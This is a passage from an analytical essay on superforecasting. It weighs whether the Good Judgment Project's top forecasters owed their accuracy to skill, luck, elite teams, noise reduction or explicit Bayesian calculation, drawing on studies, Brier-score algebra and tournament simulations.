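Shapira's main evidence was the calibration of Manifold, a prediction market. He said that events given a 70% chance there happened about 68% of the time. He took this as a sign that people can put meaningful probabilities on events without a statistical model.

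Masrani replied that this held only for forecasts up to about a year ahead, and that calibration is easy to achieve on easy questions, such as whether there will be a lot of flights at Christmas. He wanted to see the list of questions before being impressed. His point is sound, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. If half of all questions resolve as "yes", someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. Shapira answered that Manifold often had hard questions, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine.

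Chugg then cited two failures, saying that superforecasters had given the invasion of Ukraine a 15% chance before it happened, and had given a 3% chance to the United States having more than 100,000 COVID cases by March. Shapira replied that events given a 15% chance are supposed to happen 15% of the time. He was right that isolated misses prove little, and picking out the most famous ones is the same mistake as picking out the luckiest winners. A forecaster who correctly gives a 3% chance to 500 different events should expect about 15 of them to happen.

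But Shapira conceded that no single Manifold user was as consistently calibrated as the market, although some might be on the bets they chose to make. Chugg focused on this because his doubts were about individuals. A market can combine the knowledge of many people without any of them being a good Bayesian. If half the traders believe 25% and the other half believe 75%, he said, the price might settle at 50%, which none of them believes.

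On individual skill, Chugg cited a review by the forecasting researchers Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin. By his account, they found that the superforecasters' famous 30% advantage over experts shrank to about 10% when both groups were measured the same way, and that the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This is the closest he came to saying that luck might explain the results. But the experts were intelligence analysts, and a narrow or doubtful lead over them doesn't show whether luck decided who did best among GJP's own volunteers. Superforecasters could be much better than the other volunteers and still only about as good as professionals.

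Chugg also said that superforecasters typically get a Brier score of about 0.2, against 0.25 for always answering 50%, and he equated a score of 0.2 with being right 60 to 65% of the time. That range is possible, but it is near the bottom of what the score allows for a calibrated forecaster. One who is equally confident about every question and scores 0.2 will be right 72% of the time. One who is certain about a fifth of the questions and has no idea about the rest will also score 0.2, but will be right only 60% of the time.

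He said he would start to doubt his position if superforecasters' accuracy kept rising, to 70%, then 75%, 80% and 85%. Shapira objected that some events are too chaotic for anyone to predict with confidence, so even a perfect reasoner would fail this test. Shapira suggested looking only at forecasts above 70% or below 30% and checking whether those were calibrated. Chugg thought the limit on prediction supported his side, since it meant that much of the future can't be known and that probabilities don't help with it. Chugg wanted to know how much of the future people can foresee, while Shapira wanted to know whether the probabilities they give match how often the events happen.

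Masrani had addressed the second question in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, his 2020 letter to Mauricio. He discussed Scott Alexander's predictions for 2019, including 37 made at 80% confidence, of which 31 came true. Masrani wrote that this shows Alexander is right about as often as he says he will be. He argued that we could have learned the same thing from a pub quiz book, without waiting a year, so the record reveals Alexander's sense of certainty and not the objective probability of any future event. Masrani's argument is about what probabilities are, and in making it he grants that a track record can reveal a person's real ability.

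It takes many predictions to distinguish skill from luck. All five of Alexander's 95% predictions came true, but someone who was right only 70% of the time would still get all five right 17% of the time. Masrani used "probably" to qualify the conclusion drawn from Alexander's full list.

The same reasoning works against treating Chugg's 60 to 65% as negligible. In one season of 100 coin-flip questions, the luckiest few dozen people in a crowd of 2,246 would reach that level. Over all 482 resolved questions in GJP's tournament, a coin-tosser would have about one chance in 50 million of getting 62.5% right. Few volunteers answered every question, and real questions overlap, so the true odds would be less extreme. But luck would be a poor explanation if a person kept up even this modest accuracy for several seasons. Chugg himself didn't appeal to luck, and said it was unsurprising that people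 who knew a subject well and had an incentive to be accurate could beat a coin flip.

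## The case that the skill is real but comes from other causes

Chugg explains good forecasts by knowledge and incentives, without relying on luck or Bayes' rule. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), by GJP's own researchers, gives a fuller version of this explanation. It lists four causes of the superforecasters' success, which the project had earlier proposed in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Superforecasters were more intelligent, knowledgeable and open-minded than the average forecaster. They put in more effort. They learned skills useful for the task, such as giving an event a lower probability of happening within three months than within six. They worked in teams that shared more information than regular teams and discussed their successes and failures in more depth.

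Later research added steadier judgment to the list. If these advantages fully explain the superforecasters' accuracy, the step from skill to method fails.

### What accurate forecasters had in common

Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both of GJP's first two seasons and made at least 30 predictions. Together, these participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. Before each season, they took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The researchers compared the test results with each person's Brier scores, which they standardised within each question so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones. In this table, a positive correlation means people with more of the trait or habit were more accurate.

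| Trait, condition or habit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Solving abstract pattern puzzles | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Resisting an obvious but wrong answer | 0.15 |
| Active open-mindedness (taking evidence against one's own view seriously) | 0.10 |
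| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

Most of these correlations are small. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance it accounts for, so the pattern puzzles account for about 5% of the differences in accuracy. If good forecasters are more accurate because they calculate, numeracy ought to matter, but its correlation is among the weakest. But the numeracy test had only three questions, and at least 86% of people got each one right, so it could hardly separate good calculators from poor ones.

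The predictors work better in combination. A multiple correlation measures how closely accuracy follows the best weighted mix of several predictors. It was 0.31 for intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness, 0.34 for teams and training, and 0.54 for the two habits of updating often and taking time. All the predictors together reached 0.64, or about 41% of the variance in accuracy. The researchers chose the weights to fit these 743 people, and they note that the correlations would be smaller in a fresh sample. They also left the elite teams out of the main analysis, but including them did not change the results.

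The largest correlation in the table, between updating and accuracy, is partly due to timing, because someone who returns to a question in its final week has information that nobody had in the first. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast, the link with updating disappeared, as they expected, but the links with the other predictors, including intelligence, knowledge and teamwork, remained strong.

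Intelligence also seemed to matter less with practice. Scores on the pattern puzzles correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. Volunteers with lower scores may have caught up by working at the task, which would fit Tetlock and Gardner's emphasis on effort.

### Ordinary teams and elite teams

GJP assigned people to teams at random, so the team results are better evidence of cause and effect than the personality tests. In Mellers, Ungar and colleagues' first-season results, untrained people who worked alone had an average error score of 0.31 in a question's last week, on the 0 to 2 scale. Those who could also see the crowd's forecasts averaged 0.30, and those in teams averaged 0.22. These untrained volunteers gained a lot from discussion but very little from seeing other people's numbers. For people with probability training, the three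 averages were 0.29, 0.23 and 0.19, so seeing the crowd's forecasts helped them more than it helped the untrained.

Team members also received instructions on how to question one another's evidence and explain their forecasts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having teammates from that of the instructions. Within teams, people who posted more comments tended to be more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 in both seasons.

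In the second season, superforecaster teams were much more accurate than regular teams and forecast more often. Their scores averaged 0.07 in a question's last week, against 0.16 for regular teams (lower is better). Even in the first week, when there was less news, they averaged 0.25 against about 0.39. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question and answered 95 questions, compared with 1.6 forecasts and 61 questions for people in regular teams.

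Some of that lead must be due to talent, since GJP had picked these people for their scores. Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, estimated how much the elite teams added. They compared people whose first-season scores had barely earned them an invitation with people who had narrowly missed one. The two groups were almost equally accurate in the first season, so a jump in accuracy at the cutoff in the second season should be due to the invitation. They counted everyone invited, including those who declined, because the people who accepted may have been keener.

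The invitation to join an elite team improved accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035. That is nearly as large as the typical difference between forecasters in the earlier study, where the 743 participants' average standardised scores had a standard deviation of 0.29.

Horowitz and colleagues attribute the elite teams' gain to the way their members worked together. But the members also received the superforecaster title, and every elite team received training that many people just below the cutoff had not. Whichever of these mattered most, making the cutoff improved the scores of people who had been no better a year earlier than those who narrowly missed it. Explaining superforecasters' success only by how each of them reasons leaves out this effect.

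### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) tries to identify what kind of error the successful forecasters were avoiding. It illustrates its model, BIN, with a forecaster who has to predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads.

With no other information, a forecaster should give a 25% chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 on the 0 to 1 scale. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36%. This bias, a consistent error in one direction, raises her expected score to about 0.200. If she learns the result of the first toss, she will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. This information lowers her expected score to 0.125.

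Now suppose someone tells her the result of an unrelated toss, and she mistakes it for the first of the two. She will again say 50% half the time and 0% the other half, but these changes will be noise, unrelated to the outcome, and her expected score will be 0.25. If she learns to ignore the irrelevant toss and always says 25%, her expected score improves by a quarter, to 0.1875, although she knows no more about the coin than before. The improvement equals the variance of her noisy forecasts, 0.0625.

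Averaging also removes noise, even if nobody reasons any better. If four forecasters each hear a different irrelevant toss, the average of their forecasts has a quarter of the variance of a single forecast, and its expected score is about 0.203. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of tournament forecasts works almost entirely by removing noise.

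To apply the model to real questions, they imagine adding up all the evidence, past and future, that bears on an event. Call the total *T*, and choose the scale so that the event happens if *T* is above zero and the variance of *T* is 1. Call the forecaster's own reading of the evidence *F*. Then:

- bias = mean of *F* − mean of *T*
- information = covariance of *F* and *T*
- noise = variance of *F* − covariance of *F* and *T*

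Nobody can observe *T* or *F*, but all three quantities can be estimated statistically from the pattern of many people's forecasts across many questions. Using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, Satopää and colleagues estimated information at 0.44 and noise at 0.65 for trained regular teams, compared with 0.60 and 0.28 for superforecasters.

Dividing the credit for better scores is harder, because the parts interact. A forecaster who says 0% or 100% at random on a question with even odds has an expected score of 0.5. If we remove the noise first, she always says 50% and scores 0.25, and perfect information then lowers her score to zero. If we give her perfect information first, the noise still makes her answers random and her score stays at 0.5, so removing the noise afterwards accounts for the whole improvement. The researchers average over all possible orders, which here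 credits noise reduction with 0.375 and information with 0.125.

They report each contribution as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score. The following table converts these percentages into shares of the total gain. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 11% | 0% | 89% |
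| Training, for teams | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Teams against individuals, all untrained | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Teams against individuals, all trained | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 30% | 19% | 51% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 32% | 17% | 50% |

Noise reduction accounts for the largest share in every row, even for training, which GJP designed to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to interpreting the news unusually well.

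The first four rows come from random assignment, so they show what training and teamwork did. The last two are harder to interpret. GJP chose superforecasters for their low Brier scores, which very noisy forecasters are unlikely to get, so a group chosen this way will have low noise whatever the cause. The estimate for bias is also uncertain. The model gives a 73% chance that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams, but almost a 100% chance that they were less noisy. Because noise is whatever remains after the model has accounted for bias and information, it may include some systematic errors that the model doesn't describe.

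### The Bayesian's reply

A Bayesian can accept all these findings and still say that they leave out the most important part, which is how intelligence and knowledge help. These traits can improve a person's score only by changing their forecasts, and perhaps they do this by making the person better at weighing evidence. Mellers, Stone and colleagues discuss a question on whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Someone who read that most members were in favour might have expected recognition soon. Someone who knew how many ways there were to delay a vote would have given that news less weight, or in Bayesian terms, a likelihood ratio closer to one. Open-mindedness could work similarly, since a person who dismisses unwelcome news is using a likelihood ratio that is too close to one.

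This is a plausible account of how the traits help, and it fits the modest version of the vindication claim, that people forecast better if they revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. It gives little support to the strong version. The second reader does better because she has a better likelihood ratio, which she got from knowing about the United Nations. If both readers wrote out the calculation, she would still do better, because the first reader would calculate correctly from a worse ratio and get the wrong answer.

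The reply is stronger on noise. Satopää and colleagues look only at the final forecasts, not how people reached them. Someone who always started from a written base rate and adjusted it by a written likelihood ratio might well give steadier answers than someone who went by feel, and the difference would appear in the model as less noise. The researchers suggest that starting from base rates may have steadied the trained forecasters. But talking to teammates also reduced noise, and so does averaging, so low noise alone is not a sign that anyone used Bayes' rule.

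There is some direct evidence that superforecasters are better at Bayesian problems. Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave five such problems to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. In one, Sue rolls a die and draws a ball from urn A if she gets a one, and from urn B otherwise. Two thirds of the balls in urn A and one third of those in urn B are black. She draws a black ball, and the task is to give the probability that it came from urn A. The prior odds are 1 to 5 and the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 5, a probability of about 29%. Only 34% of the superforecasters came within a percentage point of this, but that was more than the 13% of regular forecasters and 5% of undergraduates who did. Superforecasters also did best on the other four problems, which between 40% and 78% of them got right.

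The regular forecasters in this comparison had worked alone and without training, while the superforecasters had both training and teammates, so the gap may reflect what GJP taught them. It may also reflect general ability, because earlier studies the researchers cite found that more intelligent people do somewhat better on tests of this kind. On three of the five problems, most superforecasters got the answer wrong even though they had all the numbers in front of them. Their records could hardly have come from a calculation that most of them failed to do here, unless they were much more careful in the tournament.

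Horowitz and colleagues analysed what teams wrote to each other and found that teams which reasoned more explicitly in probabilities were more accurate. This is further evidence for the Bayesian view, but good forecasters may simply talk about probabilities more, and a team can do that without updating by Bayes' rule.

The correlations from the 743 forecasters don't show whether explicit calculation improved accuracy, because the researchers didn't measure whether anyone calculated. Intelligence would correlate with accuracy, as it does, if the more intelligent volunteers wrote down likelihood ratios and gained accuracy from it, but also if nobody wrote down anything and the more intelligent volunteers chose better sources. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that frequent updating could account statistically for about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy. This fits the Bayesian's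 account, but it also fits the possibility, which they raise, that intelligent people enjoyed the task more and so came back more often.

The predictors leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Some of that could be due to calculation, but a Bayesian can't attribute all of it to calculation, because it also includes luck, the imprecision of short tests, and every other difference between forecasters that GJP didn't record, such as which newspapers they read.

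## Whether the superforecasters' record is more than luck

Luck must account for some of the variance that GJP's predictors left unexplained. If it also accounts for most of the superforecasters' lead, then Bayesian reasoning, or anything else, has little skill to explain. We can calculate from the Brier score how much luck to expect in one tournament, and GJP's later seasons show how much of the lead lasted.

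### What a forecasting error costs

By the same algebra that shows the Brier score is proper, a forecaster who gives an event a probability *q* when its true probability is *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is the cost of the error. Over *n* questions, the expected total is

sum of *p*(1 − *p*) + *n*σ²,

where σ² is the average of the squared errors (*q* − *p*)², and σ is the size of a typical error. The sum of *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on how uncertain the events are, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. If Ann's typical error is σ_A and Bob's is σ_B, the expected difference between their totals is *n*(σ_A² − σ_B²).

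Because the errors are squared, small ones add little to the total score. Over 100 questions, a typical error of 10 percentage points adds 1 to the expected total, and an error of 5 points adds only 0.25. If all the events are coin flips, a perfect forecaster scores 25, so someone who is always 10 points off has an expected score 4% worse.

Luck can easily hide such a small difference. MacKay (2025) shows this with coin flips in *Who has the best probabilities?* The perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores 0.25. A rival who is always 10 points off says 40% or 60%, and scores 0.16 after leaning the right way and 0.36 after leaning the wrong way. The rival's scores average 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so on a single question the variation due to luck is ten times the 0.01 that the error adds to the average score.

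Over many questions the luck averages out. The standard deviation of the rival's average score falls to 0.01 after 100 questions and 0.005 after 400, while the average penalty for the errors stays at 0.01. To win over 100 questions, the rival has to lean the right way more than 55 times, which takes one standard deviation of luck and happens about 16% of the time. Winning over 400 questions takes two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time.

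Luck matters most when every question is a coin flip. If the true probabilities were all 10% or 90%, the same errors would give the rival only about a 5% chance of winning over 100 questions. GJP's questions probably fell between these two cases, since the organisers avoided very easy ones.

### Why the best forecaster may not win

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 100 questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Each contestant had a fixed typical error σ. On a question with true probability *p*, they forecast either *p* + σ or *p* − σ at random, cut off at 0 and 1. With only two contestants, a perfect forecaster unsurprisingly won 87% of the time against someone who was 10 points off, and 99% of the time against someone who was 20 points off.

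Aldous then entered 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the best forecasters never won.

The best contestants all make nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Contestants whose forecasts are about 10 points off do slightly worse on average, but their scores vary more. There are also many of them, and a few will, by chance, err toward the actual outcome on an unusual number of questions.

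People with even larger errors can gain more from luck, but they also have more to make up. In Aldous's tournament, errors add 100σ² to the expected total, while the standard deviation of the luck is only about 8.2σ. The table below shows what happens to contestants whose luck is 2.5 standard deviations better than average, as it is for about one person in 160. (It ignores the cut-off at 0 and 1.)

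| Typical error | Expected cost | Gain from luck | Total compared with a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| 10 points | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 better |
| 20 points | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 better |
| 30 points | 9.0 | 6.1 | 2.9 worse |

With this much luck, the contestant with the best total has an error of about 10 points, about the same as the 100th most accurate contestant.

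The result depends on some contestants being nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 5, 10 or 15 percentage points, the most accurate contestants soon became the most likely to win, although many winners still came from further down the ranking. GJP's volunteers were probably more like the contestants with these larger errors, because hardly anyone could know the chance of a coup or a treaty to within a point or two.

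The simulation also assumes that contestants make independent errors, which Aldous considers a more serious departure from reality. Forecasters who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. If everyone erred in the same direction on each question and differed only in how far, the most accurate contestant would win about half the time, and the winner would rank below 100th in fewer than 1% of tournaments. Real tournaments lie between this extreme and full independence.

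Aldous writes that GJP's practice of promoting each year's top performers assumes that a good result is strong evidence of ability, and that this "deserves some scrutiny". His simulation suggests that GJP promoted some lucky people and missed some better ones. But even in his original field of simulated contestants, scores contain a lot of information about skill. A rough calculation from his settings gives a correlation of about 0.7 between one tournament's scores and the next. Luck mostly affects the order of the top scorers, and a winner who ranks 100th out of 300 in skill is still in the most accurate third.

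Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so MacKay compares two forecasters directly. If their forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores over *N* questions is at most about δ/√*N*. For forecasts that differ by about 10 percentage points over 100 questions, that is about 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

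Prizes for rank can make results depend more on luck. Suppose someone near the end of a tournament is slightly behind and believes that an event has a 60% chance. Forecasting 100% instead of 60% worsens their expected score by 0.16, but it gives them a 60% chance of scoring 0 instead of 0.16, which might be enough to overtake the leader. GJP awarded the superforecaster title by rank, so volunteers just below the cutoff had a reason to gamble. Those who gambled successfully would have become superforecasters with scores they were unlikely to repeat.

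### What happened in later seasons

A second season shows how much of the first season's result was luck. Comparing people's rankings is better than comparing their raw scores, because a new set of questions can be harder or easier for everyone. In Aldous's model, even a perfect forecaster's total score varies between tournaments with a standard deviation of about 1.8, which is larger than the effect of a 10-point error.

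If accuracy were all luck, scores in successive years would be uncorrelated, and only about 2% of one year's superforecasters, or one or two of the first sixty, would reach the top 2% again. Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock and Gardner's book, reports a correlation of about 0.65 for all forecasters and says that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

If the two seasons contained about the same amount of luck, the correlation means that roughly 65% of the variance in a season's scores came from differences between people that lasted into the next season. The remaining 35% came from luck and temporary changes in people's lives or habits.

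The meaning of the 70% is less clear. In a longer post about the same evidence, Kokotajlo takes "status" to mean a place in the top 2%, and concludes that the superforecasters' success "wasn't mostly due to luck". But GJP didn't make elite forecasters requalify each year. If the 70% counts everyone who stayed in the elite, it shows only that most of them kept volunteering. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes GJP's strategy as "culling off top performers each year" and putting them in elite teams, which fits both readings.

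If the 70% figure does refer to rank, the correlation alone can't explain it. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would put about 27% of one year's top 2% in the next year's top 2%, which is much more than luck would produce but much less than 70%.

### Why the superforecasters did not fall back

The same correlation of 0.65 implies that the superforecasters should have regressed towards the mean. On a bell curve, people in the top 2% score about 2.4 standard deviations better than average, and that lead should have shrunk to about 1.6 the following year. Yet Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no evidence of regression in the second year, and GJP later reported that superforecasters had not regressed as expected for two years in a row.

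The superforecasters' first scores probably owed something to luck, since a correlation of 0.65 leaves plenty of room for it. People chosen for extreme results will fall back unless luck played no part in those results or their performance has since improved. The superforecasters did not fall back, so something probably improved their performance.

The elite teams are the obvious possible explanation for the missing regression. Horowitz and colleagues' estimate of the benefit of an invitation is about 0.9 of the standard deviation between forecasters, almost exactly the size of the missing regression. If we add the same benefit to the calculation about rank, the share of superforecasters we expect to stay in the top 2% rises from 27% to between 60% and 70%. These figures are rough, because the estimate applies to people close to the cutoff and the standard deviation comes from a different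 sample. But they show that lasting skill, a normal amount of luck and a large benefit from the elite teams would be enough to explain GJP's results.

GJP's researchers give a similar explanation. They call superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created", and Mellers, Ungar and colleagues compare the elite teams and the title of superforecaster to a "steroid injection". In the LessWrong forum discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, a commenter points to a graph comparing superforecasters with a group labelled "top-team individuals". The gap is wide in the second and third years but not in the first, before the elite teams existed.

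Differences between forecasters also persisted without elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 volunteers, none of whom belonged to one. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted an average of only 15 questions each. On the next 174 questions, the two groups' average standardised scores differed by 0.54, nearly twice the standard deviation between individual forecasters. If the early scores had been luck, the gap would have disappeared.

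They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how closely people's scores would match their scores on an equally large set of similar questions. Alpha was 0.88, whereas it would be about zero if accuracy were luck. For half as many questions, or about one season's worth, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.79. Kokotajlo's figure of 0.65 is lower, perhaps because alpha mixes questions from both seasons and so doesn't reflect how people change from one year to the next. He suggests that volunteers might have stopped following the news after having a child, falling ill or starting a new job.

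Part of this consistency comes from the experiment, because many people stayed in the same team or training condition for both years. A volunteer with helpful teammates would do well twice. But teamwork and training correlated with accuracy at 0.30 and 0.17, which together correspond to only about 12% of the variance between people. Differences between teams would presumably add to this, but most of the consistency probably came from the forecasters themselves.

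### Effort, dropouts and easy questions

Lasting differences in accuracy can also come from lasting differences in effort. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had been a superforecaster from the beginning, says that a fairly stable group did best for several years and that even the order within it was much more stable than would be expected by chance. But this participant doubts that superforecasters are "real" except in the sense that most people don't try. Many of the poor performers had stopped forecasting, and GJP kept scoring their old forecasts.

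Diligent forecasters could also gain from small changes late in a question's run. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event doesn't happen. Someone who leaves a forecast at 30% scores 0.09 every day. Suppose it becomes clear on day 90 that the event won't happen. Someone who then changes 30% to 1% improves their average by about 10% without having foreseen anything. The superforecaster recalls making changes of this kind a couple of days before questions closed.

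This can't be the whole explanation, since the elite teams were already well ahead in the first week of a question. But it affects what we mean by skill. Someone who checks the news every morning for three years will have a consistently good record that owes little to luck, but that record doesn't show that they are unusually good at judging what the news means.

Dropout may also have affected the figures. About 86% of the 1,648 people who started the second season had taken part in the first, so more than a third of the original 2,246 had not come back. If the worst forecasters left, those who remained were more alike in skill, which would tend to lower the correlation between seasons. But if people left because they were losing interest, those who remained were unusually steady, which would tend to raise it. Mellers, Stone and colleagues' result is based on 743 people, fewer than half of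 the 1,593 who began the first season outside the prediction markets, so it is good evidence about committed volunteers but weaker evidence about everyone who signed up.

Volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so someone who always chose the easiest ones could have excellent raw scores every year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues' standardised scores remove most of this advantage, but not the advantage of habitually joining questions late, when more news is available. Kokotajlo's 0.65 may be more vulnerable, because if Tetlock and Gardner calculated it from raw scores, a lasting preference for easy questions could account for part of it.

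### Betting on no change

A simple habit can also produce good scores for years. Suppose that in each of two seasons, 80% of questions resolve with no change, such as a leader staying in office or a threatened war not beginning. Someone who always gives change a 20% chance will average 0.16, and someone who always gives it a 50% chance will average 0.25. The first forecaster will score better in both seasons without knowing which leader is in danger or which threat is serious.

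Luck still affects the scores, but through the period being forecast rather than the individual answers. If the world became less stable and 60% of questions resolved with a change, the cautious forecaster would average 0.40, while the other forecaster would still average 0.25. This reversal could not be predicted from a correlation between scores in two quiet years.

GJP's volunteers were on the correct side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% for random guessing. A habit of expecting no change could explain much of that average success. The same people also did well on questions about different regions and over different lengths of time. Mellers, Stone and colleagues attribute this consistency to a single underlying ability, but the same habit could explain it too, since volunteers who expected change too often on every kind of question would do badly on all of them.

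To separate this habit from a better understanding of events, we need to check whether people gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. Statisticians call this resolution. Someone who gives every event a 20% chance has no resolution, however good their average score. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that superforecasters had better resolution than any other group and that this explained much of their advantage.

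Even good resolution isn't conclusive, because the wording of the questions varied. One question asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria, and another asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy. Someone who always bets on no change would give the first a high probability and the second a low one. If both leaders stayed, they would appear to have good resolution without knowing anything about either country.

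The habit hurts accuracy when something unexpected happens. On the China Sea question, GJP's trained teams scored worse than untrained people working alone (1.44 against 1.31 on the 0 to 2 scale) because they had given the clash a lower probability. One question proves little, but comparing scores across many could help show whether superforecasters were only betting on no change. If they were, they would beat other people on questions where nothing changed and lose to them on questions with surprising outcomes. If they could tell the two kinds apart in advance, they would do better on both, or at least lose much less on the surprising ones than they gained on the others.

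Knowing how rarely things change may itself be a useful skill. Many experts don't seem to have it, and GJP tried to teach it by telling people to look at similar past cases. But it is a much simpler skill than following a developing crisis and revising a forecast by the right amount, and we can't tell from the persistence of the superforecasters' success alone which of the two they had.

### How well past accuracy has predicted later accuracy

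There is less evidence from after the tournament, and it mostly concerns groups. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion reported that, on the forecasting site Metaculus, a forecast combining the best predictors had put about 1.15 times as much probability on the correct answer as the community's median forecast. This suggests that past accuracy helped to identify people worth listening to. But the commenter added that the combined forecast had been doing much worse than the community on recent questions.

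More recently, superforecasters beat the market in Dominus's 2026 analysis of ForecastBench. This is encouraging evidence that GJP's selection method, or a similar one, still finds useful forecasters, though the analysis compares them with a market rather than with people whose earlier records were worse.

The record is much weaker evidence about any individual superforecaster. By MacKay's rule, if two superforecasters' forecasts typically differed by 10 points, their average scores over the benchmark's 57 resolved market questions would have to differ by more than about 0.026 for us to be reasonably confident that the gap wasn't luck. To detect a real difference of 0.01 with the same confidence, we would need about 400 questions, nearly as many as IARPA's tournament resolved in four seasons.

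The superforecasters' record therefore shows that they were skilled as a group, provided that "skill" includes effort and good habits. By GJP's figures, about two thirds of a superforecaster's first-season lead was likely to last, and the elite teams seem to have made up for the rest. The title is weaker evidence that any one superforecaster was skilled, especially if they only just made the cutoff.

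## Whether the best forecasters calculate with Bayes' rule

Superforecasters' skill counts in favour of explicit Bayesian calculation only if they actually do such calculations. Tetlock and Gardner, who profiled several superforecasters in their 2015 book, write that many know Bayes' theorem and could use it "if they felt it was worth the trouble", but that they "rarely crunch the numbers so explicitly" (quoted in Slate Star Codex).

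### What superforecasters say they do

Tim Minto, a top performer whom Tetlock and Gardner call a Bayesian, made hundreds of revised forecasts without once using Bayes' rule. He thought he probably had a better intuitive grasp of the rule than most people but probably couldn't write it down from memory. Tetlock and Gardner say most superforecasters are like him in this respect.

People are often wrong about why they reached a judgment, so we should treat forecasters' reports of their own reasoning with care. But Minto would surely remember writing down hundreds of likelihood ratios, and someone who can't recall a formula is unlikely to have relied on it. The words "most" and "rarely" are also compatible with a minority having calculated.

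Superforecasters may also have skipped the calculation because it took too long, even if it would have helped. At the rate they revised their forecasts in their first season as superforecasters, each would have had to do about 650 calculations to cover every revision. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, reports that elite forecasters complain of having too little time, and that spending ten hours on each question is hard in a tournament with thirty or more.

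Some forecasters do other kinds of arithmetic. Slate Star Codex gives the example of estimating the chance of a Korean war by multiplying the number of border incidents a year, the chance that an incident leads to war, and the chance that the war kills more than a thousand people. This calculation is explicit, but it doesn't revise a prior in light of evidence. Slate Star Codex also reports that superforecasters became less accurate when Tetlock rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5%. Such precision doesn't require a formula, since a forecaster at 85% could move to 82% by judgment alone after reading a slightly discouraging article.

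Tetlock and Mellers discussed the question with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman at a seminar. *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) describes an experiment on whether forecasters take account of the time period in a question. The researchers asked one group how likely Bashar al-Assad was to survive as Syria's president for six months, and asked a second, randomly chosen group about twelve months. People who judge only how fragile his government seems will say something like 65% in either group. Superforecasters weren't perfect, but they distinguished the two periods much better than most people.

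Kahneman asked whether superforecasters adjusted for the length of a period explicitly, by taking a monthly rate and multiplying by roughly six, or whether twelve months just felt longer to them. Mellers called it a "hybrid". She thought they asked themselves what they would say if the period were a year or two years. They also combined base rates with the details of a case a little more than other people did, and Tetlock added that they were "closer to Bayesians". Mellers was describing deliberate thought, but she didn't say that they used Bayes' rule.

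Joseph Matveyenko uses the most explicit method in these accounts. He had the best accuracy score from May to September in a small tournament at RAND, a policy research institute. According to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, he takes a base rate from historical data and then builds quantitative models, using tools such as Python. Such models can use Bayes' rule, but many don't. His success shows that a top forecaster can use quantitative models, though one winner of a small contest is little evidence of how many do.

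### How accurate forecasters revise

GJP's database records every revision, so researchers can study how people updated without asking them. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 volunteers who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data covered 481 questions from all four seasons.

The researchers measured how often each person revised a forecast, how large the revisions were, and how often the person re-entered the same number. For example, someone who enters 25%, 25% again, 45% and then 9% has made three different forecasts, with an average change of 28 percentage points, and a quarter of the entries are repeats. The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half and used the person's habits on one half to predict accuracy on the other.

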